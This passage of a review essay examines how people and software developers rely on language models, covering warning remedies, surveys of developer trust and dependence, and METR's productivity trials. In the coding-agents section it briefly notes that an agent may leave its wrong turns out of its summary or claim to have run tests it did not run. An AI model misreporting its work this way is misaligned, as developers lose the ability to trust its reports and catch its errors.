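Most products can't tell users immediately whether an answer was right, so vendors often add a warning instead. Bo and colleagues tested three remedies on two tasks, answering logic questions and estimating the number of beans in jars. Only the reminder to verify the advice made a significant improvement, and only on the logic questions.

The reminder was a fixed sentence that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Participants could do little of this, because the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources and the advice was fixed text that couldn't answer questions. The reminder may have worked just by making people reread the argument. The evidence that it worked is also fragile, because the p-value was 0.04 and a standard correction for testing three remedies would require a value below about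 0.017.

The reminder might help developers more, because they can act on it by running a test. But a developer would see it hundreds of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a notice that never changes. They suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially likely.

The second remedy coloured uncertain words, showing text in red if the model had given its tokens a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, people seemed to follow less of the advice, right or wrong. In the bean task, the share of people who almost completely adopted good advice fell from 47% to 30%. People who saw the colours also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The display seems to have made them more doubtful in general, perhaps because an unlikely word is often only unusual wording.

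The third remedy left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. For the beans, this meant doing the last calculation themselves. The share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%, counting any move towards the advice as following it. But the share who followed helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt.

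None of these remedies showed people whether a particular answer was right. A coloured word can show a developer where to look for a possible error, which a failing test would then confirm. Warnings of this kind are therefore more likely to be useful when they lead people to check the answer than when they only lower confidence.

### Why beliefs move more easily than behaviour

The companion video changed what people believed about language models but had no detectable effect on how much they relied on them. This is partly because the expected effect on reliance was small. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point in a person's average rating of a model's cognitive capacities was associated with about 18% higher odds of giving Theta's answer. In their first experiment, the companion video had raised that average by about half a point. Even if the belief caused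 the reliance, a shift of that size would raise agreement with Theta only from 75.0% to about 76.6%.

An experiment with about 150 people per group can't reliably detect such a small change. Detecting it would take more than 1,400 people per group, each answering eight questions, according to the formula used earlier to compare two prompts. The null result rules out a large effect of the video on overall reliance, but not a small one. It also suggests that reliance would change noticeably only if people's beliefs changed a lot.

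Even a large change in belief may not change a decision. Under the checking rule, a developer with a threshold of 90% who thinks an output has a 99% chance of being right accepts it without checking, and would still do so if their estimate fell to 92%. They would check only if it fell below 90%. A rating scale can therefore record small shifts in belief, while a choice between accepting and checking shows only the shifts that cross the threshold.

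The belief also has to be relevant to the choice to affect it. A belief about whether a model has intentions is little help in judging whether diving is legal at Port Royal. The machine video made a difference only when a response contradicted itself, which people could see on the screen.

Trusting one advisor more than another doesn't always change what people decide. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the AI advisor as much more trustworthy than the human one (d = 0.92), but average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 with the AI and £28.30 with a person). Greater trust in the AI would have changed little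 because the advice was nearly the same. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90.

People can also keep relying on an assistant they consider unreliable. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer in the last conversation. They were unsure of their own answer, had just heard a fluent argument and lost nothing by being wrong, which made it easy to set aside their low opinion of the assistant.

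The beliefs that experiments produce may also be shallow. People usually rate a model soon after watching a video about it, and some may give the answers they think the researchers want. In the second video experiment, people who had seen the companion video rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 if they had. Eight answers from an unreliable model undid part of the video's effect. A developer who reads a persuasive post about how models think may likewise drop the theory after the next few failures.

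### From the public to developers

These experiments mostly excluded the people who know most about the subject. Chen and colleagues turned away anyone who had studied or worked in computing, and their second experiment also excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. Rismani and colleagues chose people with little knowledge of writing assistants so that the videos would have more influence. Developers who use models every day already have theories based on experience, so a short explanation would probably change their beliefs less.

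In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 1,530 US adults with a simulated model that called itself either "I" or "The system". People aged 18 to 26 responded differently from older generations, so an average for the public may poorly predict how any particular group responds, including developers.

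The largest difference is that developers can often get feedback. When a model invents a function name, the program usually fails within seconds, and the developer learns something about both the code and the model. In the feedback experiments, this kind of information made people's reliance depend on an assistant's record. People without feedback followed an always-wrong assistant as readily as an always-right one, but that result probably doesn't apply to code that developers run and test straight away.

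It is more relevant to faults that an ordinary run doesn't reveal. For example, a query that lets an attacker read other customers' records may return the right data in every test. A developer who sees it pass gets accurate but incomplete feedback, and may trust the model more as a result. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and if the model also wrote the tests, they may share the mistakes in its code. In the experiments, the feedback was the correct answer, so it was always complete.

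Expertise may offer less protection than developers expect. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate first answers, but they were no harder to talk out of them. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant. Most participants were undergraduates, and all rated their own expertise, so an experienced engineer might do better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who know a subject can safely skip the check.

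A better experiment for this question would recruit working developers and teach a randomly chosen half about a specific way a model fails, such as that its weights contain nothing about libraries released after a certain date. Everyone would then review the same generated code, which would contain some planted errors that fit the lesson and others that don't. If the lesson improves reliance, the trained developers should check code that uses newer libraries more often than the other group, find more of the errors there, and spend no more time on correct code. If the lesson only makes them more suspicious in general, they will check more of the correct code too.

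## Over-reliance and under-reliance among working developers

Working developers know their own code and have to deal with its bugs, so they may rely on models differently from the students and volunteers in most experiments. The evidence about working developers comes mainly from surveys, company data on code changes, and two randomised trials that measured how long tasks took. Hardly any of this evidence directly measures how often developers accept wrong code or reject correct code, so researchers have to infer both.

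### Rising use and conditional trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of these respondents, 14,304 answered a question about when they trust AI output:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
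| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports a "huge increase" in trust, from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, but this may partly reflect a change in what was measured. The 2025 survey asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI tools, while the 2026 figure combines four answers that express some trust. One of these is trusting only what they can verify, and someone who holds that view might have answered "distrust" in 2025. In 2026, 23% trusted AI for many tasks, and 7% trusted it for important decisions as well.

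Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents do so every day, and that 31% of daily users spend at least four hours a day with AI tools. They mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) or to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. This fits the answers about trust, since people can judge code more easily when they know the area.

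Stack Overflow reports that favourable views of AI fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. Use rose over the same period, and favourable views stood at 62% in 2026. Comparisons between years are rough. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's channels, and that the question about use changed in 2026.

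Use can rise while trust falls because a tool doesn't have to be trustworthy to be useful. Suppose a model's suggestions are right 60% of the time, each takes two minutes to check, and a right one saves 15 minutes. The developer saves an average of 7 minutes per suggestion (0.6 × 15 − 2), and could use the model all day without trusting its accuracy. Average trust could also fall because heavier use exposes people to more mistakes, and because late adopters may have been more sceptical from the start.

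Among people learning to code, AI use rose from 63.0% in 2024 to 73.3% in 2025, while the share with moderate or high trust in AI's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. A change in the survey may explain part of that fall. The 2025 version added a neutral option, which some people who would otherwise have picked "somewhat trust" probably chose.

### Accepting code without an adequate check

Most developers tell researchers that they check generated code in some way. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) surveyed 131 software professionals, most of whom said they modified the code, asked for explanations, or used the model for ideas while coding by hand. Only a minority said they pasted code in directly. These are self-reports, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit skipping a review.

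Asking a model to explain code can be a poor way to check that code. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites studies in which some programmers used no other check, although a model can wrongly explain even code it has just written. For example, a developer might ask for a function that removes duplicate orders and get one that compares only customers' names. An explanation that the function "removes duplicate orders" would repeat the request without describing the code. Running the function on two different orders from the same customer would reveal the bug.

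The same paper cites laboratory studies in which people accepted code from GitHub Copilot without validating it, and first-time users over-relied on the tool more than experienced users did. In another study, beginners assumed that generated code was correct even after researchers had told them it might contain bugs. Spreadsheet users showed the same tendency before language models existed. They were far more likely to judge a wrong value correct than a correct value wrong, and they became more confident just from seeing the spreadsheet produce values. A developer may therefore over-rely on generated code without having any theory of how language models work.

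*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Faros AI, a vendor of engineering analytics, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed set of code changes) had all grown several times faster than their output.

These figures are consistent with over-reliance, but they don't prove it. Bugs per developer will rise if each developer ships more code. Incidents per pull request are a better measure, although they can also rise if each request contains more changes. The growth in review time suggests that many teams were spending more effort on checking but still missing problems. The figures also don't show how many incidents involved security flaws.

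### A survey of dependence

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues asked the most direct questions about dependence in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (August 2026). They surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, recruited mainly through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Data scientists were the largest group (28.6%), and 62.2% of the sample had no formal training in AI.

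The survey had 18 questions about behaviour. Seventeen used a five-point scale from "never" to "very often", while the other asked whether people would be comfortable using generated code in production without human review. Participants also described how a day without language models would affect their work. The researchers reported most of the closed answers in words, not percentages:

| Behaviour | Closed questions | Closed answers | Answers about a day without models |
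|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 5 | Most chose "often" or "very often" | 45 people expected slower or harder work |
| Over-reliance | 3 | Most would not use unreviewed code in production, but about half often put models ahead of documentation or colleagues | 19 people treated models as their preferred source of help |
| Addiction-related | 10 | On most questions, more than half chose "often" or "very often" | 35 people expected little or no effect |

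One of the 19 said, "I would wait until the LLM was available again". Senior professionals put models ahead of documentation or colleagues less often than the others did.

In answer to closed questions about addiction, many participants said they often felt restless or irritable without a language model, yet few described anything like that when they wrote about a day without one. The researchers give more weight to the written answers and conclude that use is habitual, not compulsive. That seems reasonable, but it also casts doubt on the other closed answers. For instance, a clear majority said they frequently "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs", but that question combines several behaviours. The researchers had not statistically validated the questions as scales, so the answers can't show how dependent any one person is.

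A developer can consult a model before the documentation without over-relying on it, for example by asking for a library's default timeout and then confirming it in the manual. Stronger evidence of over-reliance is that a minority of survey participants said they would accept unreviewed code in production, though the survey didn't measure whether they actually did.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

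A developer who checks every line can still rely on a tool too much by using it for tasks that would be quicker without it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested for this between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

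Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. The researchers defined the effect as

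S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that allowing AI saved time. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| Estimate | Effect on time | One-hour task with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
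| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but judging by the forecasts, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with forecasts that correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they were wrong about how much AI would help, and using it for months hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have nothing to compare the result with. The time AI saves on typing is also easier to notice than the minutes lost here and there to writing prompts, waiting and tidying up.

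These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. But in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used AI for about 84% of the tasks that allowed it, though they were free to work without it. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which can be a good reason to use a slower tool but doesn't explain why they thought it was faster.

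The trial was small, and its setting was difficult for AI. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and many complained that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Later estimates

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported the results alongside those of the first trial:

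| Developers | Effect on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Vibe Coding* describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, but METR's estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup of similar size. Both newer intervals include zero, though, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

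METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

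Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

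Developers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the question. These estimates can differ because AI can speed up a task without making it important. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week without needing the dashboard.

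Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who use AI most may have been more willing to respond. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. For two of them, it could see public results of their work, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The 2025 slowdown is still good evidence that experienced developers can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, although it is out of date as a measurement of the tools themselves. Nothing in the later data shows that developers' judgment has improved.

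### Rejecting work that a model could do

Researchers have studied under-reliance much less than over-reliance, partly because correct code that a developer deletes usually leaves no trace, while wrong code that a developer accepts may cause a failure. In METR's first trial, developers rejected more than half of the AI's output, and nobody reports testing whether any of it would have worked. Researchers could save rejected code and run it against the project's tests later. Even then, a developer may have had a good reason to reject code that passed, perhaps because it was hard to maintain.

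Refusing to use AI for a task isn't necessarily under-reliance either. Only a fifth of AI users in the 2026 survey used it on production systems, where a mistake can be expensive and hard to undo. Checking the AI's work adequately could take longer than doing the work by hand. The 12.3% who don't trust AI for most work tasks are more likely to be under-relying on it, but the survey doesn't show what their tasks are or which tools they have tried.

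Tools also improve faster than some people revise their opinions. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents and 37.9% had no plans to. In a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% used them. The samples differ, but some of the developers who had no plans to use agents probably changed their minds. They may have been right to avoid agents at the time. Developers under-rely on models when they still won't use one for a task because a model failed at it a year ago.

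Research findings can cause the same mistake. A developer who reads in late 2026 that AI makes experienced programmers 19% slower may apply the figure to current tools, although it comes from a METR trial of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's survey, its staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the earlier trial made them more realistic, but it also considers that they may give the trial too much weight. It has no independent measure of their gains, so it can't tell which is true.

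Experience could also have either effect. In the 2025 survey, 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. They may notice mistakes that others miss, or they may be used to doing the work themselves. Developers could keep a set of tasks that a model failed and rerun them after each major release to help them judge whether their distrust is still justified.

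### What coding agents change

With autocomplete, a developer can read each suggestion before accepting it. An agent may work for an hour and return changes to forty files, with later changes depending on earlier ones. The developer can read all of it, test the result, or review only the riskiest parts, and these checks catch different mistakes. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the core of a task but left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer who only tried out the new feature would have missed these problems.

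Agents also make it harder to pay attention. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. A developer who returns to a finished change has not seen the agent's wrong turns, and the agent may leave them out of its summary or claim to have run tests that it didn't.

Running several agents at once can also produce more code than anyone has time to read. Suppose five agents work in parallel for two hours, and each agent's changes take 90 minutes to review properly. The developer then has seven and a half hours of review to do. A developer who merges some of the changes unread may know that they could be wrong. Understanding the model better would help them choose what to read first, but wouldn't give them time to read the rest. Running fewer agents, or writing tests that check more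 of the work automatically, would help more.

Many teams do have a person check an agent's work before release. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still control what reaches production, even though agents are now among developers' main tools for writing and testing code. It is less clear how thorough those checks are. METR's 2026 survey asked people how they review AI's work and what permissions they give it, but METR has not yet analysed those answers.

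### Explanations other than a developer's theory

None of these surveys and trials recorded how developers think a model works and then measured what the same people accepted, checked or rejected. The MemoSync experiment came closer by measuring what people believed an agent remembered and the quality of the software they built with it. But it didn't examine their decisions about individual outputs.

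O'Brien and colleagues think that programmers' beliefs about what a tool can do and how it works probably determine their confidence in it. They cite research on program synthesisers, which generate code from a description of what it should do. Programmers who understood which tasks a synthesiser could handle knew when to use it, while those who overestimated it could waste time on tasks it couldn't do. This is evidence that beliefs about what a tool can do matter, though beliefs about how it works may matter less.

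Several other things could produce the same patterns of reliance:

- **Deadlines.** A developer may read every line on Monday and merge a similar change unread on the night of a release, with the same theory of the model on both days.
- **Tool defaults.** Most users left Claude Code on medium effort when Anthropic made that the default. An agent that edits files without asking will likewise produce more unreviewed edits than one that asks first.
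- **Skill.** A beginner may accept a faulty query because they can't see what is wrong with it, while an expert who believes exactly the same things about language models spots the fault at once.
- **Employers.** A company that tracks how much its staff use AI can raise use without raising trust, and one that requires a second reviewer can increase checking without changing anyone's beliefs.

Researchers could partly separate these influences by following the same developers over many tasks. Before opening each output, a developer would estimate how likely it was to be right and give a reason, such as "it has already run the tests". The researchers would record whether the developer accepted, checked or rejected the output, and later establish whether it was correct. Comparing each decision only with others by the same developer would remove most differences in skill and employer. The researchers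 would still have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and urgency, because when a task is hard, a developer may both expect more errors and check more carefully. Asking for an estimate every time might make developers more careful than usual, so the researchers should skip the question on some tasks.
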